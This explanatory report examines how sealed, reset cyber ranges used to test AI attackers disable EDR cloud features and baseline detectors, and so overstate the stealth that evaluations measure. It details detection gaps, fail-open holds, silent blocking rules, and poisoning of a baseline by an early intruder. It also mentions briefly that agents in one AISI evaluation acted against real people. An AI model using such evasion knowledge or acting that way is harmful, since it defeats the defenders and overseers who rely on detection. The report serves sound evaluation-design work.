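# How isolated and short-lived cyber ranges weaken endpoint detection and distort the measured stealth of AI attackers

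## What endpoint security products do outside the endpoint

A cyber range is a network of real or virtual machines for practising or testing attacks and defences. *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards institute NIST, describes a simulated copy of an organisation's local network, with its systems, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet with its own web pages, browsers and email. Government agencies, companies and universities train people on ranges. More recently, evaluators have used AI models as the attackers. They start a model on one machine, give it a goal such as finding a protected piece of data, and leave it to work through the many steps alone.

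*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports one of the best-known of these tests. It was run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. AISI's range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. However, the range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, had already listed poor representation of defensive monitoring as a weakness of older hacking exercises, and AISI announced that its later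 ranges would include endpoint detection.

An endpoint is a computer, such as a laptop or server, on which people or programs do their work. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software that records activity on such computers, raises alerts on suspicious behaviour and can block or contain it. Vendors usually sell it together with an antivirus component, which concentrates on files. An alert notifies whoever watches the network, but the activity continues unless someone steps in or the software blocks it. Whether the software blocks or only alerts can depend on a setting. In what Microsoft calls passive mode, for example, its Defender Antivirus scans files and reports threats but leaves them in place.

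Measured stealth is the share of runs, or of attack steps, for which a test records no detection within its observation time. The result depends on which unit is used. Suppose a model completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in a version with EDR, and two of the steps raised alerts. Measured stealth would be 30/32, or 94%, by steps, but zero by runs. A single alert may be enough for a competent analyst to discover the attack.

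Evaluators want this number because a successful break-in doesn't show whether defenders would have detected it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, but no security team watched it and neither people nor AI responded to incidents. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre concluded in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results are not evidence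 that a model could evade a capable security team.

Attack and evasion skills can also develop at different speeds. The evaluation firm Irregular scores evasion separately. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives that model 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evasion, compared with 94% and 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests on *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges for testing AI attackers, agents completed a fair share of the attacks but also triggered honeypots (decoy systems that legitimate users have no reason to touch) and left warning signals.

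### From an event to a verdict

Suppose an attacker copies a program that no security company has seen before onto an office computer and runs it. Microsoft Defender is the example here because Microsoft documents the stages Defender goes through; other vendors divide the work differently.

Defender runs its first checks on the computer itself. It compares a file with signatures, which are patterns from known malware, and applies looser rules that catch modified versions. Small machine-learning models classify the file within milliseconds, according to Microsoft, and an emulator unpacks the program and examines how it would behave. Once the program is running, other engines scan its memory and match its behaviour against predetermined rules. These checks need only the file, the running process and the detection content already on the computer. Microsoft designed Defender to work offline as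 well, but the detection content becomes outdated without the updates that Microsoft sends through the day. Those updates can't reach a sealed network, so its computers rely on whatever content its builders last loaded.

If the local engines reach no clear verdict, the computer queries the vendor's cloud service about the reputation of a file, address or certificate. This cloud lookup sends a small amount of metadata: the file's hashes (short fingerprints computed from its contents), its signer, the process that launched it and the address it came from. The vendor's models analyze this metadata along with signals from other customers' machines. Microsoft says the result often comes back within milliseconds. Depending on the case, the computer either holds the file until the result arrives or lets it open during the analysis.

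If the metadata is not enough to classify a file, the vendor's service can request the file itself. Classifiers that read its full contents take seconds, and the computer can keep the file from running in the meantime. The vendor can also detonate the file, which takes longer. This means running it in an isolated machine called a sandbox and recording which files it creates, which settings it changes and which addresses it contacts.

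Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) traces one file through all these stages. At 11:17 on 24 October 2017, a user in St Petersburg downloaded ransomware disguised as a Flash update. The local scan marked it as suspicious, and so did the metadata models in the cloud, though with too little confidence to block it. The computer locked the file and uploaded it. Within seconds, a neural network gave it an 81.6% probability of being malware, but the default blocking threshold was 90%, so the program ran. Detonation then raised the score to 90.7%. When a customer in Ukraine downloaded the same file at 11:31, Defender blocked it, and from then on it could recognise the file by its hash alone. In those 14 minutes, nine customers had encountered the ransomware without protection.

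These figures are old, and the vendor chose the case. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes a faster case, in which cloud classifiers blocked the file in real time and a copy reached Microsoft less than a minute after the first encounter. The sequence of stages still matches Microsoft's current documentation, though, and the Bad Rabbit case shows how much depended on one setting, since a customer with a stricter threshold could have blocked the file at 81.6%. It also shows that an attack on one customer can help protect others. That benefit shrinks against an attacker that builds a new tool for every target, because no earlier victim has reported the file. The classifiers and the sandbox can still analyze such a tool if it reaches them.

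Even when a program passes every file check, the EDR software records which processes start, what launched them and which machines they contact. It sends these records to the vendor, which runs further detection on its own servers, known as vendor analytics. In Defender, a suspicious sequence of events on the computer triggers cloud models that analyse the whole process tree in real time. Microsoft lists techniques ranging from the first exploit to lateral movement (spreading from one computer to the next) and data theft. An analysis that combines records from several computers has to wait for the last record to arrive, so its alert may come minutes or hours after the attack began.

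Some suspicious events involve no file to scan or detonate, such as a payroll clerk's account logging on at two in the morning, with the right password, to a server it has never used. This logon is odd only compared with earlier activity. Baseline detection flags departures from activity previously observed in the same network, using a record of which accounts use which machines, when and from where. Checking a logon against that record is quick, but building the record takes a learning period, which can run to weeks, before the detector can alert reliably. Some baseline detectors run on the vendor's servers and others inside the customer's network. If the intruder then runs commands on the server, vendor analytics may catch those without any history of the clerk's habits.

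Human analysts may add a last stage. Microsoft sells the services of such analysts. It advises penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their systems, to run one test without the analysts and a separate one with them.

### Connection and history

Machines in an isolated range cannot reach the internet, so they cannot reach a security vendor's servers. Evaluators create a short-lived range for each run, or reset it from a snapshot (a saved state of its machines), so it has hours of history at most. These are separate limitations, and a range can have either without the other, though people often speak of both as one lack of realism.

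| Network | Example | Detection that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Connected, long-lived | A company's working network | Every stage |
| Connected, short-lived | A lab that testers create on rented cloud machines for one run, with EDR that reports to its vendor | Local engines, cloud lookup, detonation and vendor analytics, but no reliable baseline detection |
| Isolated, long-lived | A stand-alone range that a school keeps running all year | Local engines; baseline detection too, if the detector runs on site |
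| Isolated, short-lived | AISI's Zero Energy | Local engines |

A staging environment, a copy of the working network where an organisation tests changes, falls between that network and a laboratory. AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in its own staging environment, and reports that the detection systems there exactly mirror those in production. Such a copy can keep the connection to the vendor, but fewer people do their ordinary work in it, so its baseline of normal activity is probably thinner.

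A range can run for a long time without giving its detectors a useful history. Mathur quotes AISI as saying it ran all the Zero Energy evaluations with the internet off, which cut off any connection to a vendor. The repeated runs also began from the same starting position, which implies that the range was reset between them. According to Help Net Security, the network had no real users, so even after a month a baseline detector would have learned little beyond how idle machines behave. The school's range has the same problem during the holidays.

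Internet access in a cyber range helps detection only if the defended computers can reach the EDR vendor. An evaluator may let the attacking agent use the web to read documentation and download tools while keeping the target machines isolated. The agent then has more of a real attacker's resources, but the EDR still can't use its vendor's cloud services.

Testers can also delete a short-lived range before a detection arrives. If Bad Rabbit's first victim had been a virtual machine that testers deleted after ten minutes, they would have recorded no detection, although Microsoft was blocking the file by the fourteenth minute. Security practitioners call a detection "delayed" when it arrives after the action, once the vendor has analysed a file or learned of a technique.

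Evaluators still have sound reasons to build ranges this way, including containment and repeatability. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls that followed a cyber evaluation in which some agents used their internet access to act against real people. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses five independent attempts at The Last Ones, and AISI once compared seven models on two ranges over 122 runs. These scores would mean little if each model inherited the changed passwords and leftover tools from the previous one.

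Snapshots also save time. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a snapshot lets evaluators reuse that work immediately. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from SpecterOps, which helped AISI build its ranges, offers many copies running at the same time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours, by Help Net Security's figures. If every run had to wait for three weeks of learning, the range would be idle 97% of the time.

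## What vendors say stops working without a connection

In an isolated range, a security product can lack several protections even when all of them are switched on in its settings. Microsoft turns on Defender's cloud protection by default but states that it needs an active internet connection to work. In a sealed network, the setting stays on but Defender's cloud queries go unanswered. Microsoft's documentation mostly describes what happens when an administrator turns the setting off. It gives much less detail about what happens when an evaluator leaves the setting on and cuts the network.

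Microsoft's list of features that depend on cloud protection includes cloud lookups, detonation, emergency updates and several rules against risky behaviour. It also includes tamper protection, which stops changes to the security settings, and EDR in block mode, which removes malicious files that EDR scans find, including those that another vendor's antivirus missed.

The list doesn't separate features that need a live connection from those that only need the setting turned on. Tamper protection may therefore survive in a range if the builders enabled it before sealing the network. They should check this by trying to turn the antivirus off, because an intruder who gains administrator rights may well do the same. If the intruder succeeds only because the range is isolated, every later step of the attack will look stealthier than it would on a connected network.

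### Block at first sight

Microsoft built its "block at first sight" feature for malware that nobody has reported before. Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight* describes the sequence that Bad Rabbit went through, in which the feature looks a file up in the cloud and, if the result is inconclusive, locks the file while the cloud service analyses a copy.

Defender holds the file for 10 seconds by default, and administrators can add up to 50 more. If the check hasn't finished by then, the file may run. Engineers call this "failing open." In an isolated range the check can't finish, so the longest setting delays the attacker by a minute per file, which is negligible for an AI agent whose run lasts 15 hours.

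A case that Microsoft published in 2017 shows a full exchange between Defender and its cloud service. On 20 April that year, a user downloaded Spora ransomware disguised as a browser font. Defender's local scan found the file suspicious, though not clearly malicious, and queried the cloud at 03:53:21. Within 312 milliseconds, the service requested a copy of the file and instructed Defender to keep it locked. The upload finished at 03:53:23. A classifier then put the chance of malware above 95%, and the service sent back a new signature at 03:53:28. Defender had removed the file by 03:53:29.

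The exchange took eight seconds, within the default 10-second hold. Without a connection, Defender would have released the file after at most 10 seconds. Its behaviour rules might still have stopped the ransomware once it began encrypting documents, so a failed file check doesn't always mean a missed attack. Like Bad Rabbit, this is an old case that Microsoft chose, but the current documentation still lists the 10-second default.

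It is harder to judge how much detection depends on this exchange. In the same account, Microsoft says that Defender's local engines block most new threats, and that Defender consults the cloud in "relatively rare cases" and asks for a copy of the file even more rarely. If so, an isolated computer keeps most of its protection against files. However, Microsoft also reports that about 96% of the malware files it blocked appeared only once, on a single computer. Such files, which include any tools that an AI agent writes for itself, probably need the cloud's classifiers more often than the average file.

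Block at first sight uses the cloud only for files that were downloaded from the internet or that Windows assigns to its "Internet zone", which limits how much protection isolation removes. An intruder who compiles a tool on the victim's computer, or copies one from a neighbouring machine, may avoid the feature on a connected network too. If so, isolation doesn't reduce the feature's protection against that tool. Ordinary cloud lookups cover more cases, since Microsoft says that a program's behaviour can also trigger one.

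The restriction can also matter in a connected lab. If the attacker's machine is inside the range, Windows may treat its files as internal. Block at first sight would then stay inactive, whereas a real intruder's download from the internet would have triggered it.

### Sending files to the vendor

A separate setting controls which sample files Defender uploads. By default, it automatically uploads file types that rarely contain personal information, such as programs and batch scripts, and asks the user before uploading others. In a range without people, nobody answers, so those other files probably never leave the computer. An administrator can choose to send everything, which Microsoft says is necessary to upload macros (small programs) embedded in Word documents.

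At the other extreme, an administrator can forbid uploads. Defender still sends metadata, but block at first sight stops working and the vendor has no file to detonate. Evaluators who don't want to give an AI model's attack tools to an outside company might choose this setting. Their lab's cloud lookups would work, but it would lack the analysis that caught Spora.

### Updates and behaviour rules

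Microsoft says ordinary signature updates can take hours to prepare and deliver, while its cloud service can deliver the same protection in seconds. It also sends emergency updates within minutes when a new threat appears, but only to customers on its more expensive plan. An isolated range receives no emergency updates and gets ordinary ones only if its builders import them by hand.

The behaviour rules are more complicated. Attack surface reduction rules block actions that malware commonly takes, such as a Word document starting another program. Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules reference* describes 19 of them and names cloud protection as a dependency for three:

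- a rule that blocks programs unless they are common enough, old enough or on a trusted list;
- a rule against scripts whose authors have disguised the code;
- a rule that provides extra protection against ransomware.

The first of these rules could stop almost any tool that an attacker has just built, because no other computer has run it. Microsoft says that customers must enable cloud protection to use the rule, but doesn't specify what the rule does when the setting is on and the service is unreachable, so only a test on the range itself can show what happens. If the rule lets unknown programs through, the range makes the attacker look stealthier, and if it blocks them all, the range is stricter than a real network.

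Microsoft's documents are also inconsistent. Its list of cloud-dependent features leaves out the rule on disguised scripts but includes a rule that blocks untrusted programs on removable drives. The reference lists only the antivirus itself as a dependency for the removable-drive rule. On a third page, on the requirements for all the rules, Microsoft calls cloud protection critical to how they function and says the network must allow connections to it.

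That page also requires Defender's components to be no more than two versions behind the latest release. Microsoft updates two of them, the platform and the scanning engine, every month, so a sealed snapshot stops meeting the requirement after about three months. Zero Energy took five months to build. A range that used Defender and took about as long to build could miss the requirement before its first run, unless the builders updated the software.

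The reference lists no cloud dependency for the other 16 rules. Two of them target methods intruders use to move through a network. One stops programs from reading passwords out of LSASS, the Windows process that handles sign-ins. The other blocks processes started remotely with PsExec or WMI, two common tools for running commands on other computers. Both should still work in an isolated range if its builders turn them on. Microsoft leaves the LSASS rule off by default.

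Even so, a working rule may produce no alert for the evaluator to count. When the LSASS rule blocks a program, it writes to the event log but raises no EDR alert or pop-up. The PsExec rule shows a pop-up but raises no EDR alert. Microsoft ties the alerts and pop-ups for some other rules to cloud protection, so in a sealed network those rules might stop an action without notifying anyone. An evaluator who measures stealth only by EDR alerts would then record the blocked step as undetected.

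### Silent failures

Defender records failed updates in the Windows event log. Event 2001 means a signature update failed, and event 2003 means an engine update failed. Event 2012 records an error in the service that delivers signatures from the cloud, and Microsoft advises checking the internet connection when it appears. An evaluator who collects these logs would have a strong hint that the computers are cut off from the internet.

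Microsoft's list of Defender events has no event for a cloud lookup that gets no answer, or for a suspicious file that Defender releases when the hold expires. Defender does log event 1150 every hour to record that the antivirus is running and healthy, along with its version numbers. Event 1151, a more detailed health report, records the age of the signatures and whether real-time protection and behaviour monitoring are on, but it has no field for the cloud connection. A computer in an isolated range could therefore log that its antivirus is healthy throughout an attack.

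Operators have to check the connection themselves. Microsoft provides a command that tries to reach the cloud service and reports an error if it can't. Operators can also test with a harmless file that Defender detects only when the connection works. If the file runs, cloud protection is not working, according to Microsoft's *Cloud-delivered protection*. A fully isolated range can't download the file, but a connected lab can use both checks before each run.

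These checks matter because a lab can be partly connected. Microsoft's services use different addresses for lookups, updates and uploads, including 20 for uploaded files. A firewall that allows the lookup addresses but blocks the upload addresses would leave lookups working and stop detonation. Before Windows trusts a connection, it also downloads a list of certificates that their issuers have withdrawn. Microsoft warns that if proxy settings prevent this download, the servers will appear to respond successfully but the cloud protection connection will still fail.

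The vendor's console is also slow to show that a computer has lost its connection. Microsoft may mark a computer as inactive once it has sent no signals for more than seven days. For VMware's Carbon Black Cloud, another EDR product, the limit is 30 days, according to Dell's *VMware Carbon Black Cloud Sensor Status Description*. A computer that loses its connection at the start of a 15-hour run would still count as active at the end under either rule.

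Defenders also lose some of their ability to respond. Red Canary, which monitors such products for its customers, explains in *Troubleshooting Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Sensor Issues* that poor communication between a computer and Microsoft affects sending files for deep analysis, blocking files and cutting an infected computer off from the network. Human defenders in an offline exercise would lack those actions even if an alert reached them.

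### Products built for sealed networks

Miller (2023), in *Cloud is at the Core of Microsoft Defender Services*, concludes that all the Defender services require an internet connection and are not useful to customers without one. Defender's local antivirus engines still run offline, so the conclusion applies mainly to the EDR service. Miller points offline customers to Endpoint Protection, an older antimalware product formerly part of Microsoft's System Center suite.

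For disconnected computers, Microsoft suggests loading updates from a shared folder, limiting which devices people can plug in, and allowing only approved programs to run. These measures make sense for a factory or a military site. In a range they would change the attack, because an AI agent might be unable to run its own tools at all. Such a test would be weak evidence of whether an ordinary company would notice the agent.

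Other vendors divide the work between the endpoint and the server differently. Broadly, SentinelOne's product makes most of its decisions on the endpoint. Its endpoint software uses some models to scan files before they run and others to analyse behaviour afterwards, and both kinds keep working without a connection. An isolated computer loses access to the vendor's current reputation data and any server-side analysis.

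CrowdStrike's Falcon relies more on the cloud. Its sensor streams activity records to CrowdStrike, which does much of the analysis there and has human analysts search the records for intruders. The sensor also has its own model and behaviour rules, so some blocking continues offline. It can store records while offline and send them when it reconnects, such as when a laptop comes back online after a long flight. In an isolated, short-lived range, the evaluator deletes the computer before it reconnects, so CrowdStrike never receives the stored records.

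Elastic sells software that customers can install in an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection. The customer runs the server that stores the endpoints' activity records, along with the detection rules that search them. That server can still link events on several computers, which preserves much of what vendor analytics does elsewhere. Endpoints normally fetch new detection content from Elastic, but in an air-gapped network they can fetch it from a local copy that someone has to keep up to date. The customer does without the vendor's analysts and gets no new rules until the next import.

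A private reputation server, such as Kaspersky Private Security Network, restores a smaller part of the lost protection. The customer hosts a copy of the vendor's reputation database, and endpoints send their lookups there instead of to the vendor. The server can identify known malware and known legitimate programs without any data leaving the network. The database has no entry for a tool that an attacker has just built, so the server can report only that the file is unknown, and the vendor's classifiers and sandbox never receive a copy. That result still has some value because some products treat unknown files with more suspicion.

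These designs also vary by version and licence, so readers can learn little about what was running in a range from the product name alone. A useful test report would include the release, the date of the last content update and the servers the endpoints could reach.

### Reading the documentation

The vendor documents describe how a product should work but give no detection rates. Counting the features lost offline does not show how much detection drops, because the features overlap. Losing the cloud lookup and detonation makes no difference for a tool that a local rule would also catch, but a tool that only detonation would catch goes undetected. Measuring the difference requires controlled tests of the same product with and without a connection.

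Microsoft sells cloud services and recommends leaving them on, so it has a reason to stress what customers lose offline. A company that sells an air-gapped edition has a reason to downplay that loss. Statements that go against a vendor's interest deserve more weight, such as Microsoft's admission that Defender lets a suspicious file run if the cloud service doesn't answer in time.

The table covers Defender first and then the two kinds of private server. "None listed" means that Microsoft's event list has no matching entry.

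| Function | What it depends on | Behaviour offline | Warning to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local signatures, models and behaviour rules | Content on the computer | Continue, with content that grows older | Events for failed updates |
| Cloud lookup | Microsoft's servers | No answer; Defender has only its local checks | None listed |
| Block at first sight | Cloud lookup and automatic uploads | Suspicious file may run after 10 to 60 seconds | None listed |
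| Detonation | Uploaded files | Stops | None listed |
| Emergency updates | Cloud service and the right plan | Do not arrive | Event 2012 if the signature service reports an error |
| Three cloud-dependent behaviour rules | Cloud protection | Unclear; needs a test | None listed |
| The other 16 behaviour rules | Mainly software on the computer | Should continue if enabled and current | Some block without an EDR alert |
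| Vendor analytics | Activity records that reach Microsoft | Stops | Computer may show as inactive after seven days |
| Private reputation server | Local copy of the vendor's database | Recognises known files only | Varies by product |
| Air-gapped analysis server | Customer's own server and imported rules | Continues, with rules that grow older | Varies by product |

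## Detection that must first learn what is normal

A new range has what engineers call a cold start problem. If evaluators created the network this morning, a baseline detector has no past activity to compare an intruder's with, even if the range is connected to the vendor.

### From counts to an alert

A baseline detector begins by counting events. Microsoft Sentinel, a service for collecting and searching an organisation's security records, includes user behaviour analytics. According to Microsoft, these analytics take in Windows events such as successful and failed logons, logons that receive special privileges, and newly started processes. Other detectors count network connections or measure how much data an account reads.

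The detector then needs something to compare those counts with. Sentinel compares an account with its own history, with the user's peers and with the whole organisation. Cortex XDR, an EDR product from Palo Alto Networks, makes similar comparisons. The company's *Analytics Concepts* gives the example of comparing the number of ports a computer accessed with that computer's own past. The choice of comparison can decide the result. When a payroll clerk opens the tax archive for the first time, this is unusual compared with her own history, but it looks ordinary compared with colleagues who open it every week.

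A simple rarity score shows how the counts turn into an alert. Suppose the clerk's account could log on to any of 50 machines. Each machine gets the score

−log2((c + 1) / (N + 50))

where c is the number of times the account has logged on to that machine and N is the account's total number of logons. The fraction estimates the chance that the next logon will go to that machine. Adding 1 to each count, which statisticians call smoothing, prevents a chance of zero for a machine that the clerk simply hasn't used yet. Since there are 50 machines, the total rises by 50 and the chances still add up to 1. The logarithm expresses the chance in bits, and each extra bit means that the logon is half as likely.

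| Logons so far | Machine | Estimated chance | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Never used | 1 in 55 | 5.8 |
| 5 | Used once | 2 in 55 | 4.8 |
| 600 | Never used | 1 in 650 | 9.3 |
| 600 | Usual machine, 300 logons | 301 in 650 | 1.1 |

After five logons, the gap between a machine the clerk has never used and one she has used once is only one bit, which is too small to act on because she has hardly used any machines yet. After 600 logons, the gap between a never-used machine and her usual one is more than eight bits.

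The last step is to apply a threshold. If the detector alerts at 8 bits, a logon to a never-used machine can't trigger an alert until the account has made 206 logons, which happens on the eleventh day at 20 logons a day. Until then, the detector raises no alert whichever machine the account logs on to, even if an intruder is using the account.

Lowering the threshold to 5 bits removes the wait, but every machine scores 5.6 bits when there is no history. The clerk's first logon therefore raises an alert, and so does her first logon to each new machine. Even after 600 logons, the low threshold would flag any machine she had used 19 times or fewer.

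Commercial models are more elaborate. GuardDuty, a threat detection service for customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses a neural network that learns the probability distribution of users' API calls (the requests they make to cloud services). AWS says the model can predict whether an action is part of a user's normal work even the first time the user does it. The simple score can't, because it treats all never-used machines alike. GuardDuty also factors in how relevant an unusual action is to security before it raises a finding. But its model still has to learn from activity in the customer's own account.

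Detectors also differ in how much recent activity they examine. Some judge a single logon, while the detector in Palo Alto Networks' *New Administrative Behavior* compares 12 hours of a computer's activity with a 30-day profile. An evaluator who deletes the range after two hours may therefore cut short both the activity such a detector examines and the history it uses for comparison.

### Documented learning periods

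Vendors publish learning periods for individual detectors, and these vary widely even within one product. Microsoft Defender for Identity monitors domain controllers, the servers that handle sign-ins for a Windows network. Microsoft lists learning periods of five days to four weeks for the product's alerts that need one. Microsoft's *Other security alerts* describes one detector that needs both 30 days and at least five remote connections by the user in that time.

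Palo Alto Networks' *Analytics detection time intervals* (2024) defines a detector's activation period as the shortest span of log data it needs before it can alert, and its training period as the span of past data it uses to build or update its baseline. For the alert *Rare NTLM Access By User To Host*, these periods are 14 and 30 days. This alert covers roughly the clerk's case, an unusual logon by a user to a machine with NTLM, an older Windows sign-in method. Palo Alto's Cortex XDR uses the same two periods in its alerts for an unusual program and an unusual file-sharing connection.

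Elastic's *New terms rules* describes rules that alert when a value, such as a program's name, appears for the first time within a period that the customer chooses.

| Product and detector | Learning period or history | While history is short |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender for Identity: queries about users and groups | Four weeks per domain controller | Silent |
| Defender for Identity: unusual additions to sensitive groups | Four weeks per domain controller | Not specified |
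| Defender for Identity: directory searches | 15 days per computer | Silent for at least the first 10 days after installation |
| Defender for Identity: network mapping through DNS | Eight days | Not specified |
| Defender for Identity: password guessing | One week | Silent |
| Defender for Identity: unusual remote (VPN) connections | 30 days and five connections per user | Not specified |
| Microsoft Sentinel: machine-learning anomaly rules | Typically 7 to 21 days | Not specified |
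| Sentinel: user behaviour analytics | Looks back 5 to 180 days, depending on the comparison | Not specified |
| Palo Alto Networks Cortex XDR: unusual logons, programs and file-sharing connections | 14 days before an alert, 30 days of training | Silent, as most of its detectors are |
| Elastic: new terms rules | 1 to 90 days, which the customer chooses | Too many alerts |

Some of the learning periods in the Microsoft entries may already be out of date, because Microsoft (2025) announced that it would move Defender for Identity's older alerts to a new detection platform by early January 2026. An evaluator should check the periods for the installed version.

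Most of the alerts on Microsoft's list have no learning period because they detect signs of a particular attack. For example, one fires when somebody presents a sign-in ticket for an account that doesn't exist, and another fires on any use of a honeytoken, a decoy account that nobody should touch. These alerts still work in a short-lived range if its Defender for Identity sensors can reach Microsoft. An intruder may trigger one within the first hour by stealing passwords with a well-known method, but probably won't by logging on normally with a stolen password.

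However, Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about four alerts, including the one for DCSync, in which an intruder poses as a domain controller and asks a real one for its password hashes. The list of alerts gives no learning period for DCSync, but according to the page on thresholds, lowering the threshold makes the alert fire without waiting for a learning period. Many attacks that take over a whole Windows network include DCSync, so a range's builders should test the alert before relying on it.

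### Silence and over-alerting

Raising no alerts during the learning period makes sense for a customer who has just installed the product, because it avoids many false alarms in exchange for a few weeks of weaker protection. A short-lived range is shut down before those weeks are over, and an evaluator who doesn't know about the learning period may attribute the missing alerts to the attacker's stealth.

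The learning period can also start late. Microsoft's four-week period for queries about users and groups starts when each domain controller receives its first such query, which on a quiet range may come from the attacker. The 15-day period for directory searches starts separately for each computer, so a machine added in week three needs its own 15 days. Palo Alto's detectors sometimes pause after an upgrade and start a new activation period, so even an old range can face another wait.

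Customers can skip some of this waiting. Microsoft offers a test mode for Defender for Identity, limited to 60 days, which sets every adjustable threshold to low and triggers alerts whether or not learning has finished. Microsoft warns that some of these alerts will concern legitimate activity. For password guessing, the detector at the lower setting ignores what it has learned and tolerates fewer failed attempts. The alerts an evaluator gets in test mode come from a stricter fixed rule, so they are poor evidence of what the same product would do after a month in an office with its normal settings.

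Elastic's new terms rules behave like the low threshold in the clerk's example. Elastic warns that a window with too little history produces excessive false positives, because many ordinary values look new. In a one-hour-old range, almost every program is new, so such a rule could flag most steps of an attack and most legitimate activity. Elastic's *Rare User Logon* describes a milder form of the problem, in which a newly created account may briefly trigger the alert while the model learns.

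The same lack of history can affect the context that analysts see. According to Sentinel's older documentation, it marks an account as new if it was created within the past 30 days, and records whether a user is logging on to a device for the first time in 180 days. In a day-old network, every account is new and nearly every logon is a first, so these labels can't help an analyst tell the attacker from the staff. Sentinel also rates how much damage a compromised account could do, but only if the directory lists the user's manager, and a range's builders could easily leave that field blank.

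According to Palo Alto Networks' *Analytics alerts and Analytics BIOCs* (2024), Cortex XDR automatically disables alerts from a detector that reaches 5,000 matches in 24 hours. A misconfigured script that repeats the same odd logon every few seconds could reach that number in a day, and an intruder's logon would then raise no alert from that detector.

Even a mature baseline might miss some intruders. Palo Alto gives its unusual-logon alert a severity of "informational", presumably because people often have innocent reasons to use a new machine. A busy security team might never read it. The cold start removes an alert that may have been weak evidence on its own, though an analyst could have combined it with others.

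### Simulated users in a range

Range builders often add simulated users, which are scripts that imitate office work. These scripts can give a baseline detector something to learn from, and they produce harmless activity that defenders have to tell apart from the attack.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of that harmless activity by running the same range with and without simulated users. The range had 37 virtual machines. An automated tool called Lore attacked it for two hours at a time, while a software agent tried to stop the attack by shutting machines down or blocking their traffic. The simulated users exchanged emails, opened files and used internal websites on set schedules. A simulated administrator sometimes used PsExec or WMI, which intruders also use.

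The researchers began with runs that had no attacker, so they could treat every sign of an attack as a false alert. In each 30-second interval, the average chance of a false alert for each attack step was 1.7% without users and 3.3% with them, or about four and eight false alerts per step over a two-hour run. Windows Defender and the mail server generated events even on the network without users.

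The extra alerts made the defending agents perform worse. The researchers gave each run a penalty that combined the value of the machines Lore broke into with the disruption from the agent's own actions. Against a version of Lore that took the fastest route to a payroll server, adding simulated users raised the three agents' average penalties by 80%, 101% and 109%, mostly because the agents shut down or blocked machines in response to false alerts. An agent that did nothing had a lower average penalty than any of them, because this version of Lore broke into few valuable machines and defensive actions added large penalties.

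The simulated users raised costs by only 5% to 14% against another version of Lore, which explored the network more randomly. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that this version's scans were already setting off alerts on the office computers, much as the users did. If so, background activity hides careful attackers more than noisy ones, and two AI models could score the same in a range without simulated users but differently in one with them.

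Five people experienced in log analysis also defended the network, always with simulated users present. Against the direct version of Lore, three of them averaged a cost of 2,956, compared with 5,812 for the best software agent and 2,883 for doing nothing. Against the exploring version, the other two averaged 2,875, compared with 8,597 for the best software agent. The group was very small, but the people were clearly better than the software agents at ignoring false alerts.

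The study didn't test detectors that learn a baseline. Its monitoring software, Wazuh, compared events with fixed rules, including 586 from a public collection. The study found that an empty range produces fewer false alarms even with rules like these, which need no history. It is still unknown how much a baseline detector would gain from simulated users. It would have gained little in this range, because the researchers restored the network from a snapshot before every run and began the run only half an hour later, which left little time to learn what is normal.

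Two mistakes in the study also show how easily a range can hide an attack. The machine where Lore started ran no monitoring software, although the researchers had intended it to, and the system failed to recognise any event as a connection to another part of the network. An evaluator who measured stealth from these records would have counted all such connections as undetected, whatever the attacker's skill.

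### Laboratory evidence and working networks

Researchers have long warned about detectors that work only in the laboratory. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why organisations rarely used machine-learning anomaly detectors that had done well in research. They pointed to the variety of ordinary network traffic, the serious consequences of errors and the shortage of good training data. Arp and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, listed laboratory-only testing among ten common pitfalls. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of the pitfalls in each.

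A detector can also do well in a laboratory for the wrong reason. If all the attacks in a data set come from one address, for example, a model may learn to recognise the address. Nyberg and colleagues describe a check in which researchers train a simple decision tree to imitate a complex model, then ask an expert whether the features the tree uses make sense. When they tried this on one of their own agents, the tree couldn't fully represent how the agent made decisions.

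They acknowledge a related weakness in their method. They chose which alerts to treat as signs of an attack after running Lore and the simulated users in the same network for a week. Their system therefore suited that attacker and those users from the start, and its error rates might be worse elsewhere.

Tests of AI attackers usually take a detector designed for working offices and install it in a laboratory. Some of Palo Alto's detectors may still work well there because the company's engineers set the detection limits in advance, using statistics on malicious activity around the world rather than data from the customer's network. For detectors that do learn locally, the quality of the test depends on what they learn from.

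### An attacker who is already in the baseline

A detector can learn to treat an intruder's habits as normal. Suppose the clerk's account has made 600 logons and the detector alerts at 8 bits. An intruder's first logon to a server that the clerk has never used scores 9.3 bits and raises an alert. If the intruder had visited the server twice during the learning period, the score would be 7.8 bits and the detector would not raise an alert.

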